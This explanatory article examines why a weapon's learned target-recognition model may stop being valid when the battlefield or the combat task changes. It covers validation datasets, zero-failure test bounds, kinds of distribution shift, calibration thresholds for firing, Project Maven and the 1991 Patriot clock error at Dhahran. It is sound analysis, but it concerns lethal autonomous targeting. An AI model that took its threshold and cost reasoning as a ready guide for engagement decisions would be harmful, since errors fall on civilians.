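# Why a weapon's learned model may no longer be valid when its environment or combat task changes

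## What does a weapon's learned model do, and what does validation show?

Automatic target recognition is software that finds and classifies possible targets in the data from a weapon's sensors. Militaries have used simple forms of it for decades. The Israeli Harpy of the late 1980s is a loitering munition (a drone that circles an area and then dives into a target) that homes in on radars. Its tracking functions are simple enough to behave predictably, according to *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025). Many newer systems rely on a learned model, which is software whose behaviour developers set by training it on examples instead of writing out rules. The Russian Lancet, a loitering munition widely used in Ukraine, is one of them and reportedly uses AI to find its targets.

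Before fielding a weapon that uses a learned model, a military gathers evidence that the model is good enough for a stated use under stated conditions, a process called validation. Even careful testing shows only how the model performs in conditions like those of the test. The results may no longer apply, even though the software is the same, if the war moves from farmland to desert, the enemy brings in a new vehicle, or a commander uses a model built for counting trucks to choose which trucks to strike.

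### From sensor image to engagement

A loitering munition flying over a road might use a learned model to find vehicles in its camera frames, each of which is a grid of numbers. In detection, the model marks regions of the frame that probably contain an object, usually with boxes. In classification, it then gives each box a label from a list that the developers fixed in advance, such as tank, truck or car. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a report from the US Naval Postgraduate School, point out that a classifier with n categories must fail on an object of some further kind, unless one category is "none of the above" and the method has special support for it. Without that category and support, the model gives a vehicle that is not on the list the label of one that is.

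The model gives each label a confidence score, say 0.87 for "tank". This score is a product of the same training as the label, so only measurement can show whether boxes with a score of 0.87 are right 87 times in 100. If they are, the score is calibrated and can be read as an 87% chance that the object is a tank. Designers set a threshold and discard whatever scores below it. With a low threshold, the system catches more tanks but also mislabels more tractors as tanks, so choosing the threshold means judging which error is worse.

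One frame is weak evidence, so tracking software links the boxes from successive frames into a single moving object and estimates where it is going. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons, lists the functions that software may take over in an engagement: acquiring, tracking and identifying potential targets, cueing them to an operator, ranking them, timing the shot, and guiding the munition in the last seconds.

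When a person can intervene depends on the type of weapon. With a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator selects an individual target or a specific group, such as one formation of tanks, and the software may do the rest. Selecting a type of target, such as any tank of a certain model, does not count. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further intervention, although a person can still stop an operator-supervised one before the damage becomes unacceptable. The department classes "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous, even though a person might not look at the image after launch. The operator chooses the targets before launch, and tactics are supposed to make it likely that only those targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on.

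These categories are less distinct in practice. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that one loitering munition may switch between human-authorised and AI-executed modes depending on the mission. The department's *DTE of AS Guidebook* (2025), on testing autonomous systems, still lists the directive among the governing policies, but its terms are still disputed. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, finds no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

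Human approval is not an independent check on the model, because the operator sees a picture on which the software has already drawn a box and written "tank". Kroll and Berzins review a large literature on people who supervise automation, which finds that their attention fades, they mistake which mode the machine is in, and their skills decay from lack of practice. Studies they cite found that people rate a machine's advice below a human's, regardless of its real quality, yet follow it more often. Safety depends on whether the operator would notice that the model had gone wrong and could still do something about it.

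### Training, testing and release

A learned model is a long formula with adjustable numbers in it, its parameters, often millions of them. Write θ for the parameters, so that the model turns an image x into an output f(x; θ). Developers collect images, have people label them, and run a program that adjusts θ over and over to shrink the average error on those examples. Then they measure the error on test images that played no part in training. Suppose the test images are a fair sample from a distribution P, meaning a range of situations together with how often each occurs. The measured error is then an estimate of

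R_P(θ) = average of error(f(x; θ), y), over images x and true labels y from P.

In use, the images come from a different distribution, Q, and nobody has measured R_Q(θ). The test result applies in use to the extent that Q resembles P. Any difference between P and Q is called distribution shift.

The value of a test therefore depends largely on where its images come from. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets rules for the operational testing of AI-enabled systems, distinguishes four datasets. Developers fit the model to a training dataset and tune its settings on a "validation dataset" from the same population. Despite its name, the validation dataset is used to build the model and does little to validate it for use. A test dataset is used to measure the finished model, but developers and testers share it, and it may also come from the same population. Only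 the independent test dataset stays hidden from the developers, and it must include examples unlike the training data. The manual concentrates on models trained on labelled examples and leaves out reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature.

The usual scores are accuracy, precision and recall. Accuracy is the share of outputs that are correct. Precision is the share of objects labelled "tank" that are tanks, and recall is the share of tanks that received the label. A useless model can still have high accuracy. Kroll and Berzins mention the search for periscopes, where almost every picture shows empty sea. If 10 pictures in 10,000 contain a periscope, a program that always outputs "empty" is 99.9% accurate but has a recall of zero.

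After release, the owner of the weapon has to decide what happens to θ. A fixed model keeps the same parameters from one tested release to the next. The alternative is continual learning, in which the model changes repeatedly as new data arrive, and it comes in two forms. In batch retraining, developers train a new version away from the weapon and then release it. In in-service learning, the weapon's own model changes during use, with no new release. (A tracker that updates its estimate of a truck's position is not learning in this sense, because θ stays put.)

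The distinction between fixed models, batch retraining and in-service learning matters because a test result applies only to the parameters that were tested. If the model is fixed, its test results can stop applying only because the environment or the use has changed. Batch retraining produces new parameters, which testers can examine before each release. The Department of Defense requires test plans to state when, how and how often models are trained, and it also wants fielded systems to be able to return to an earlier version. If a model learns in service, after a week of operations the weapon may be using parameters that nobody has tested.

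### A specification made of examples

Testers compare ordinary software with a written specification. Kroll and Berzins distinguish verification, which compares the program's behaviour with the specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification captures what the people who want the system intend. A rule such as "never fire outside this area" allows both checks, but nobody can write a comparable rule that defines "tank" in terms of pixel values. Developers instead supply thousands of labelled pictures, which, together with the measure of error, make up most of the specification. Kroll and Berzins ask what a tester can validate or verify against without an explicit specification.

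The specification omits anything the training pictures omit. If every tank in the training set stands on grass, the data can't show whether the label applies to the vehicle or only to the vehicle on grass. Kroll and Berzins retell a story, which they think is probably apocryphal, about a model that told Soviet tanks from others by the lighting, because most of the Soviet photographs were taken at night.

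Novak (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Machine Learning (ML) Acquisition and Policy Implications*, describes an experiment in which Google researchers used one training process to produce fifty versions of an image recognition model. All fifty did well on the ordinary test, but their results on stress tests varied widely. Some that coped with pixelated images did poorly on high-contrast ones. The experiment was not about weapons, but most learned models are developed the same way, by training on many examples and testing on similar unseen ones. Passing such a test therefore does not show how a military's model will perform on images unlike those in the test.

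Engineers also cannot fix a single wrong output the way they would correct a line of code. The model's behaviour is statistical, as Kroll and Berzins explain, so testers have to measure error rates over many cases, and a good overall rate can hide a very poor one for some subset of the data. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* acknowledges that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components.

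Engineers can also write rules that limit where and when a weapon may fire, and check that it stays within those limits whatever the model outputs. Kroll and Berzins think such limits permit strong safety claims, though the claims rest on assumptions that are hard to validate. The limits also don't ensure that a target inside the permitted area is actually a tank.

### When validation lapses

A validation claim concerns one version of a model, for one use, at a stated level of performance, under stated operating conditions, meaning the places, seasons, sensors and targets that the evidence covers. Kroll and Berzins would add a period of time, because the world changes while the model stays the same. The model is invalidated when the test evidence no longer supports the claim made for it. Kroll and Berzins give the example of a targeting system tested on land in a temperate zone and then used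 at sea in the tropics or near deserts. Dust clouds, which may have been rare in the tests, may be common there.

A model can become invalid even if its software stays the same and its accuracy does not fall. A kitchen scale long overdue for calibration may still weigh correctly, but its owner no longer has grounds for relying on it. A commander whose model is no longer valid also lacks those grounds, and may have no other way to check the model's output. However, a model that mislabels some trucks remains valid if the claim made for it allowed for that many mistakes.

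No day of war repeats a day of testing, so strictly speaking, every model is invalid in war. Kroll and Berzins call the assumption under all such models, that past patterns will continue, generally false but useful in certain cases. Validity therefore depends on which differences matter to the model's output. Judging that takes knowledge of the terrain, the sensor and the targets as well as statistics, and competent testers can disagree about it.

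Training a model on data from many environments does not show that it works in all of them. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a weapon trained on many biomes but validated only in temperate Europe. It may do worse in the tropics or East Asia than its training would suggest, partly because developers who keep adjusting a model to the place where they test it can fit it too closely to that place.

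The 2012 version of the American directive required testing to "ensure" that weapons function as anticipated, but the 2023 version requires "sufficient confidence" that they will. Paul Scharre, in his notes on the new text for CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, calls this a softer requirement. The new wording is also closer to what a finite number of tests can show.

### What a clean test record is worth

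How much confidence testing can give is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose testers run n independent trials and see no failure, and let p be the true chance of failure in each trial. The chance of a clean run is (1 − p)^n. To find how large p could be before a clean run became a one-in-twenty surprise, set

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the "rule of three", which Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, describe as very accurate for large n. With 3,000 trials and no failure, testers can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/3,000, or 0.1%. (Confidence in this sense describes the test procedure and has nothing to do with the model's confidence score.)

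A failure rate of 0.1% would mean about ten failures in 10,000 uses. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a statistical reminder for surgeons, warns against assuming that a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong so far, and the warning applies equally to weapons testing.

The bound also assumes that the trials are independent. Three thousand frames of one tank from one flight amount to far fewer than 3,000 independent trials. If the frames instead come from 30 flights, and frames from the same flight tend to succeed or fail together, the effective n is closer to 30 and the bound closer to 10%. Trials of an earlier version of the model cannot simply be added to the count either, because retraining has changed the parameters.

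The bound also depends on the conditions in which the trials took place. Suppose all 3,000 trials were independent, but only 30 took place in dust. For dust alone, n is 30, and the bound is again about 10%. If the weapon is then used where half of its engagements take place in dust, the same record of no failures is compatible with an overall failure rate of nearly 5%, almost fifty times the original figure. With no trials in dust, the record would put no limit on how often the model fails there.

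## How can a change of surroundings invalidate the model?

More dust only makes a known condition more common. When a war moves to another region, targets may also look different, fewer of the vehicles in view may be targets, and some vehicles may be of kinds the developers never saw. These changes affect a model differently, and some are much easier to correct than others.

The differences are easiest to state in terms of the joint distribution P(x, y), the probability that an image x and a true label y occur together. It factors in two ways:

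P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y).

P(x) is how often image x occurs, and P(y | x) is the chance that the object in image x is of kind y. P(y) is the share of objects that are of kind y, and P(x | y) describes how objects of kind y look to the sensor. P still stands for the test conditions and Q for the conditions of use.

### Four kinds of shift

In covariate shift, the images change but the right label for any given image does not:

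Q(x) ≠ P(x), while Q(y | x) = P(y | x).

A detector tested in summer might have to find vehicles against snow, or a drone tested at high altitude might have to fly under low cloud and see trucks from the side. An expert would still label each picture by the same rule, but the tests rarely included many of these kinds of pictures. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) also lists causes inside the machine, such as blurred cameras, worn mountings that vibrate more, and a module that assumes Celsius when the rest of the system supplies Fahrenheit. Replacing a thermal camera, even with a better one, can also give the model pictures unlike those in its tests.

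Prevalence shift is a change in how common each kind of object is, while objects of each kind look the same as before:

Q(y) ≠ P(y), while Q(x | y) = P(x | y).

This can happen when civilians return to a district that they had fled. Tanks and cars look as they did, but many more of the vehicles are cars. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, think this assumption suits recognition tasks, because the object causes the image. A tank looks the same to a camera however many cars share the road. The literature has at least eight names for prevalence shift, according to *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), including "label shift", "prior probability shift" and "target shift". (The "target" in "target shift" is the label that the model has to predict, not something to shoot at.)

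In concept shift, the same images call for different labels:

Q(x) = P(x), while Q(y | x) ≠ P(y | x).

If an army captures enemy tanks and puts them into service, a picture that would once have shown an enemy tank may now show a friendly one. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025), a white paper that argues for regulating the classifiers in such weapons, gives changes of uniform and of legal definitions as examples of how the correct label can change. A commander who redefines which vehicles count as targets also changes the correct label, but that is a change of task and can happen without a change of surroundings.

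An unknown class is a kind of object that occurs in use but never occurred in the tests:

Q(y) > 0 for some y with P(y) = 0.

The enemy may field a new vehicle, or an aid agency may bring in a type of lorry that is not in the training photographs. A model that has to pick from a fixed list of object types gets every such object wrong, so if one object in ten is new, its accuracy cannot exceed 90%.

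Researchers disagree about which type of shift unknown classes fall under. Hodge and colleagues count them as label shift. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, put them under "semantic shift", which they define with the formula for concept shift. It is practical to treat them separately from prevalence shift because the correction that Lipton and colleagues propose for a change in prevalence weights each class by Q(y)/P(y), which would require dividing by zero for an unknown class.

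A real change of surroundings, such as battle damage, usually combines several kinds of shift. A tank that has lost its side skirts is still a tank but looks different, which is covariate shift. If the model's job is to pick out working tanks, weeks of fighting can also cause concept shift, because a picture of a motionless, outwardly intact tank may now show an abandoned vehicle, whereas in the tests it always showed a working one.

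### When targets become rare

Prevalence shift can make a detector's alarms nearly worthless even if the detector works exactly as it did in the tests. Take a detector that raises an alarm for 95% of targets and for 5% of other objects. If a share π of the objects are targets, Bayes' rule gives the share of alarms that are right, which is the detector's precision:

precision = 0.95π / (0.95π + 0.05(1 − π)).

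For 10,000 objects, the numbers come out as follows.

| Share of objects that are targets | Correct alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
| One in ten | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| One in a hundred | 95 | 495 | 16% |

Accuracy and recall are both 95% in every row, so a commander who watches only those two figures would see no change. Yet when one object in a hundred is a target, about five alarms in six are false. An operator who learned to trust the alarms in a district full of tanks would be badly misled after civilians returned.

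The model's confidence scores also become inaccurate when the proportion of targets changes. Suppose a score of 0.87 was calibrated when half the objects were targets, so that the odds in favour of a target were 0.87:0.13, or about 6.7:1. If only one object in a hundred is now a target, the odds before anyone looks at the image fall from 1:1 to 1:99. The odds for the same image with the same score fall by the same factor, to 6.7:99, so the detection is right about 6% of the time. Lipton and colleagues make a similar point about a cough, which is weak evidence of pneumonia in normal times and much stronger evidence during an epidemic.

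A weapon may face this shift on its first day of use. Developers commonly train vision systems on equal numbers of examples from each class, as Lipton and colleagues note, but real scenes rarely contain the classes in equal numbers.

This kind of shift is the easiest to repair. If engineers know the new share of targets, they can recompute the scores without retraining the model. Lipton and colleagues prove that engineers can also estimate the share without new labels, because the detection and false-alarm rates stay the same as in the tests. In the example, the share of objects that set off an alarm is 0.95π + 0.05(1 − π). If 5.9% of objects do so, the share of targets, π, must be 1%.

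The repair works only if the other objects look as they did in the tests. Suppose the test set contained only cars, but the returning families drive tractors with trailers, and the detector raises false alarms for 10% of these vehicles instead of 5%. If targets still make up 1% of objects, the detector would raise alarms for almost 11% of objects. Using the same calculation, the military would estimate the share of targets at 6.5%, more than six times the true share.

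### Accidental cues

Covariate shift can harm a model that has not learned the correct rule for every possible image, even though the right label for each image stays the same. Training rewards the use of any feature that reduces error on the examples. Piratla (2023), in *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild*, explains that some features go with the label everywhere, while others go with it only in the places where the developers collected their data, as grass does if every tank in the training set stands on it. Puscas, in *AI and International Security*, a report from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, imagines a military ground vehicle whose navigation system has encountered trees beside warehouses so often that it relies on the association.

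The best-known illustration is a story, probably apocryphal, about a neural network for detecting tanks. In the usual version, US Army researchers train a network to spot tanks hidden among trees. It does perfectly on photographs that the researchers held back from training, but no better than chance on a new set. Someone then notices that all the pictures with tanks were taken on cloudy days and all those without on sunny days, so the network has learned to recognise the weather.

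Piratla retells this as something that happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects many versions, finds no original source for any of them. In some versions the photographs of tanks were the sunny ones, in others the photographs of empty forest were, and in one the clue was how a laboratory had developed the film. The story Kroll and Berzins retell, about Soviet tanks photographed at night, appears to be another version. The essay traces the story to a talk in Los Angeles in the early 1960s. By his own account, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin suggested from the audience that the speaker's network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones, but nobody seems to have shown that he was right.

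The essay also argues that the story exaggerates the danger. Developers now commonly standardise the brightness of images, train on randomly altered copies of them, and start from networks already trained on a million or more varied pictures. A model trained this way is unlikely to rely on a cue as crude as brightness. The criticism is fair, but military radar data contain a documented case of a subtler cue.

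The MSTAR dataset, still a standard benchmark, contains radar images of military vehicles that Sandia National Laboratory gathered in the 1990s. The scenes are all flat grassland, but the radar echo from the ground differs between images of different vehicle classes. Earlier researchers had found that networks could guess the vehicle better than chance from patches of background alone.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) measured how much the background matters when the vehicle is also in the image, in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*. They divided each image into the vehicle, its radar shadow and the background, replaced these regions with noise in every combination, and averaged how much each region added to the model's score for the right class. (This average is the Shapley value from game theory.) Across eight networks, the background accounted for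 between 27% and 50% of the total contribution, even though all eight had test accuracies between 93% and 98%. The most accurate network also relied most on the background, which contributed 50%, against 27% for the vehicle.

Li and colleagues had started that network from one trained on ordinary photographs, which is one of the safeguards the essay describes. This raised test accuracy from 55% to 98% and reduced the network's use of the background, but half of the contribution still came from the grass.

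An ordinary test could not expose the networks' reliance on the background, because each vehicle had the same grass behind it in the training and test images, and the radar's downward angle differed by only two degrees. When Li and colleagues evened out the contrast between vehicle and background across the classes, the networks relied less on the background, although the larger ones could still use its texture. They did not test the networks on new terrain, so their figures don't measure how much accuracy the networks would lose there.

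### How much error can a shift add?

If each error counts for something between 0 and 1, a short calculation puts a ceiling on the damage. Write ℓ(x, y) for the model's error on one image. The difference between its average error in use and its average error in the tests is

R_Q(θ) − R_P(θ) = Σ ℓ(x, y) · [Q(x, y) − P(x, y)],

where the sum runs over every combination of image and label. Combinations that have become rarer contribute zero or less, so leaving them out can only make the sum larger. For the rest, ℓ is at most 1. The difference is therefore no larger than the sum of Q − P over the combinations that have become more common. That sum is the total variation distance, TV(P, Q), which is also the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to any single event. Hence

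R_Q(θ) ≤ R_P(θ) + TV(P, Q).

The distance runs from 0, when the two distributions are identical, to 1, when they have nothing in common. If 30% of the scenes in use are of a kind that could not have occurred in the tests, and the other 70% are just like the tests, the distance is 0.3. For a model with a test error of 2%, the guaranteed upper limit on error then rises from 2% to 32%, though the real error might still be 2%. Further testing under the old conditions would measure the 2% more precisely but would not reduce the 30% added by the new scenes.

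This bound is often too pessimistic to be useful, because it counts differences that may not affect the model. Suppose a replacement camera leaves a faint, fixed pattern on every frame. No frame from the new camera could have come from the old one, so the distance is 1 and the bound allows an error of 100%, even if the pattern doesn't affect the model. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, add that nobody can estimate this distance accurately from a finite sample without knowing more about the distributions.

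They derived a different bound, which counts only those differences that could matter to a given family of models. It applies to models that choose between two labels, such as "enemy" and "not enemy". Leaving out a correction for the size of the sample, it is

R_Q(θ) ≤ R_P(θ) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ.

Any two models in the family disagree on some fraction of images from the tests and some fraction of images from use. The divergence d(P, Q) is twice the largest difference between those two fractions across all pairs of models. Estimating it requires images but no labels. Engineers can approximate this kind of divergence by mixing images from the two settings and training a classifier to identify which setting each came from. If even a good classifier cannot separate them, the settings are similar for models of that kind.

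The term λ is the lowest total error, R_P plus R_Q, that any single model in the family could achieve across both settings. Measuring λ requires labels from the new setting, because it includes the error there. Ben-David and colleagues treat a small λ as the relevant case, in which some model does well in both settings, even if nobody has found it.

In the captured-tank example, suppose one type of tank makes up 20% of the images in both settings, and that these tanks were all hostile in the tests but are all friendly now. The images are the same, so d is zero. But any model that relies only on the image must mislabel each of these tanks in one setting or the other, so λ is at least 20%. A team could compare a million unlabelled images from the front with the test set and find no difference, even though a model with a 2% test error would label at least nine in ten of these friendly tanks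 as hostile.

Using unlabelled images more cleverly does not solve this problem, because the task is impossible without some assumption about how the distribution changes, according to Lipton and colleagues. Ben-David and colleagues tested their theory by classifying product reviews as positive or negative, where it is reasonable to assume that language works in much the same way across products. In a war, somebody has to check the assumption on the ground, for instance by finding out who is driving the tanks.

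The correction for sample size is also a serious obstacle. It grows with the flexibility of the family of models, which theorists measure by a number called the VC dimension. At a VC dimension of one million, which is not high for a large network, a military would need hundreds of millions of unlabelled images from each setting to bring the correction alone below 100%. For such networks, the bound is more useful for identifying what a military would need to know than for calculating a practical figure.

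### An enemy who reacts

Both bounds allow for the worst case, in which the new scenes are exactly the ones the model gets wrong. In most civilian uses that would be an unlikely coincidence. Rain, for example, does not get heavier because a self-driving car handles it poorly. But an enemy has good reason to seek out conditions in which a weapon fails and stay in them, so Q comes to depend on θ. Spam filters and fraud detectors face the same problem, but an enemy in combat usually has a stronger motive to exploit failures because their life may be at risk.

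Enemy troops can invalidate a model without understanding it. They notice which vehicles get hit and when, and they change their habits. They also disperse, take cover and re-equip in response to artillery and other threats unrelated to the model. Colijn and Podar observe that the surroundings on which developers trained a system keep changing as a conflict goes on. Deliberate searches for a model's weaknesses are also becoming easier, because an adversary can use AI to find them. Holder, Langley and Loyall (2025) say this makes attacks increasingly hard to anticipate.

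Even an enemy who changes nothing produces a shift, simply by losing vehicles. Imagine 100 vehicles of each of two types. The model finds 95% of one type and 50% of the other, for a recall of 72.5%. If strikes destroy every vehicle that it finds, the survivors are 5 of the easy type and 50 of the hard type. On the next pass its expected recall is

(0.95 × 5 + 0.50 × 50) / 55 ≈ 54%.

Each type is as easy to find as before, but most of the remaining vehicles are of the type the model is poor at finding. An effective weapon therefore tends to destroy the targets its test score depended on.

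The enemy also limits the data developers can gather. Hodge and colleagues note that some data are too dangerous to collect, which is plainly true of close-up pictures of a hostile army in combat. UNIDIR, the institute that published Puscas's report, also released a study of data problems by its researcher Arthur Holland Michel. In announcing it, UNIDIR said that autonomous systems cannot always be expected to perform in the field as they did in testing, because conflict is harsh and adversarial. *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, a Popular Science article on the study, mentions that hostile forces can also manipulate data collection. The training set may then be misleading before the weapon is used.

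However, vehicles that stay hidden or move only in bad weather to evade the model are less useful to their own side, so the model can harm the enemy even while its recall is falling. An enemy who never sees the model's output may also draw the wrong lesson from a missed strike and adopt a precaution that doesn't affect the model.

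## What happens when the combat task changes?

A change of task can make a model invalid even if everything in front of its sensor stays the same. Suppose an army validates a model for counting military trucks on a road, so that planners can estimate how much the enemy is moving. In the test, 100 military trucks pass. The model misses 20 of them and labels 20 farm lorries as military, so its total is still correct. If a commander then uses the model to choose which trucks to strike on the same road, with the same traffic, one in five of the vehicles it picks will be a farm lorry.

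Hodge and colleagues describe a safety engineering procedure that should prevent this. Engineers work out how a learned component could contribute to harm in the complete system, derive the component's requirements from that, and test it against them. If the component's role changes, its requirements change too, and the old test results are evidence only about the previous requirements.

The task changes if commanders want a different kind of target, if the consequences of mistakes become more or less serious, or if the model's output has a more direct role in the decision to fire. It also changes if a model trained to fight is used against a new opponent or with a new partner. This also changes the model's inputs, because the opponent's or partner's actions are part of its environment.

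### New target classes

Some changes to the target list require almost no extra work. If a model has separate labels for tanks and armoured personnel carriers, and a new order covers both, testers can recompute its error rates from the old results. Mistaking a carrier for a tank no longer counts as an error, so the model may score better than before.

Narrowing a label is much harder. Suppose the order covers only trucks that carry ammunition, but the model has a single label for trucks. If one truck in ten carries ammunition, even a model that recognises trucks perfectly would pick the right vehicle one time in ten. A higher confidence threshold doesn't help, because the score reflects only whether the object looks like a truck. Developers would have to collect and label new pictures, and if the ammunition is under a tarpaulin, the pictures may not show which trucks carry it.

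"Lawful target" is a similar label. Whether an army may legally attack a truck depends on who is using it, for what, and who is nearby. A calibrated score of 0.99 for "military truck" is useful evidence, but it doesn't mean that a strike has a 99% probability of being lawful.

### How sure must a weapon be?

Let p be the probability that an object is a lawful target, given everything known about it. Write C_FP for the cost of a wrongful engagement (a false positive) and C_FN for the cost of a missed target (a false negative), and count correct decisions as free. Engaging has an expected cost of (1 − p) · C_FP, and holding fire has an expected cost of p · C_FN. Engaging is the less costly choice only if

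(1 − p) · C_FP < p · C_FN, which rearranges to p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The threshold is 0.5 if a wrongful engagement is as bad as a missed target, and 0.99 if it is 99 times as bad.

The rule is a simplification, because the laws of war forbid some attacks no matter how much harm a missed target would cause, and nobody can measure that harm in the same units as the harm from a wrongful engagement. But anyone who sets a threshold chooses a ratio between the two, even if unintentionally. Setting the threshold at 0.8, for instance, means treating a wrongful engagement as four times as bad as a missed target.

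The ratio can change from one mission to the next. In the podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson describes an argument she has heard about a possible war in the Pacific. The US could treat a section of sea as hostile once commercial ships had had time to leave, and might then accept algorithms that can detect a vessel but can't identify it. The same algorithms would be far more dangerous in a city, and even at sea they could put American ships at risk.

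Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.99 takes one line of code, but the model then has to be calibrated at 0.99, where errors in the score do the most harm. Suppose an inflated score makes a weapon fire at an object whose true probability p is below the threshold t. Compared with holding fire, the extra expected cost is

(t − p) · (C_FP + C_FN).

A missed target counts here as 1 unit of harm, and the model's score overstates p, the probability that an object is a target, by four percentage points. If firing at a non-target is equally harmful, the weapon should fire only when p is at least 0.50. Firing at 0.46 then adds 0.04 × 2 = 0.08 units of expected harm compared with holding fire. If firing at a non-target is 99 times as harmful as missing a target, the threshold is 0.99, and firing at 0.95 adds 0.04 × 100 = 4 units, fifty times as much.

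Testers also have the least evidence about scores above the 0.99 threshold. By the rule of three, they need about 300 independent detections above it, with no errors, to state with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such detections are wrong. If only one object in twenty scores that high, they need about 6,000 test objects. A model that only just met the threshold would probably fail this test. Good average calibration doesn't show that these scores are reliable, because there are too few of them to affect the average much. Even scores that pass the test can become far too high if targets become rarer.

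### From an analyst's screen to a trigger

Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, began in 2017 as an aid to people who watched drone video. According to Manson, five people in one case watched the feeds all day and still missed a lot. A model that drew boxes around possible vehicles could help analysts even if many boxes were wrong, because a false box took only a moment of their attention.

The programme's first chief wanted a digital map on which a user could click on a white dot, take its coordinates and strike. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, American staff used Maven to find Russian forces and sent the Ukrainians "points of information", a term meant to fall just short of the legal definition of a target. The Ukrainians sometimes sent a weapon within seconds, which leaves little time for anyone to catch a false detection.

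Errors also add up differently when an output triggers a weapon. Suppose a model labels a parked bus as a tank in one frame out of every thousand. An analyst would see a box flicker and vanish. If a weapon fired at the first frame that passed its threshold, the chance of a mistaken shot within 1,000 frames, about half a minute of video, would be

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

This calculation assumes that the frames are independent. Successive frames resemble one another, so the real chance would probably be lower, and designers can make the weapon wait until many frames give the same result. Even so, the error rate per frame is a poor estimate of how often the complete weapon would fire at a bus.

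Manson says that engineers took Maven algorithms that had been used to find things like tanks in satellite images and tried to adapt them to run on a drone, giving them a huge amount of data on Chinese ships. The algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, but she concludes that automatic target recognition has not been successful on the autonomous drones the US is developing. The viewpoint, the targets and the role of the output had all changed at once. She also blames late deliveries, infighting and the difficulty of fitting AI to many kinds of drone, so the model may have caused only part of the trouble.

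### The Patriot at Dhahran

Hand-written software can fail for the same reason. The US Army originally designed the Patriot air defence system to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles in Europe, which would fly at up to about Mach 2. A battery would operate for only a few hours in one place to avoid detection. In the Gulf War of 1991, the Army used Patriots against Iraqi Scud missiles, which fly at about Mach 5, and generally kept the batteries in permanent positions. On 25 February, a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track a Scud, which hit a barracks and killed 28 Americans.

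Congress's auditors traced the failure to a rounding error, as GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) explains. To follow a missile, the computer predicted where it would appear next and ignored radar returns from anywhere else. The prediction depended on the missile's speed and on the time, which the system counted in tenths of a second and then converted with too little precision. The resulting clock error was about one part in a million. If ε is that fraction, T the time since the computer last started and v the speed of the target, the search area was off by roughly

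ε · T · v.

After one hour of running, the clock was off by 0.0034 seconds and the search area by 7 metres. After about 20 hours, the search area was off by 137 metres, enough to put the target outside it. The Dhahran battery had been running for about 100 hours, so its clock was off by 0.3433 seconds and its search area by 687 metres. If "a few hours" means four, going from a Mach 2 target and four hours of running to a Mach 5 target and 100 hours made the search area's error more than sixty times as large.

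The Army was warned of the problem on 11 February, when it received Israeli data showing a 20% shift after eight hours. Officials assumed that other units did not run their systems for that long. They released a correction on 16 February but did not work out how long a battery could safely run. A message to users on 21 February mentioned "very long run times" without giving a number. Restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

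Correcting the clock did not show how well the Patriot performed its new task. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found that two principal documents did not support the project manager's claim of success against 70% of the Scuds.

A comparable fault in a learned model would be harder to find, because no line of code contains the model's assumption about how fast targets fly. With the Patriot, engineers could read the code, see that the error grew in proportion to running time, and extrapolate from the Israeli figure to a limit of 20 hours.

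### Learning to fight in a simulator

Some learned models choose manoeuvres instead of labels. Such a model is called a policy, and it turns the current situation into an action, such as a movement of the stick. Developers usually train it by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its parameters to increase that reward. This takes many trials, and data from real aircraft are scarce, expensive and often classified, so developers use simulators. According to *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026), how much of what the policy learned still works in a real aircraft depends on how closely the simulated aircraft, sensors and weapons match the real ones.

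The result also depends on the opponent. V(π, σ, M) is the average result of policy π against opponent σ in world M. Testers can measure V for the opponents and simulator they have, but in combat both σ and M are new. DSIAC, a US defence information centre, notes that it is often impossible to model an adversary precisely.

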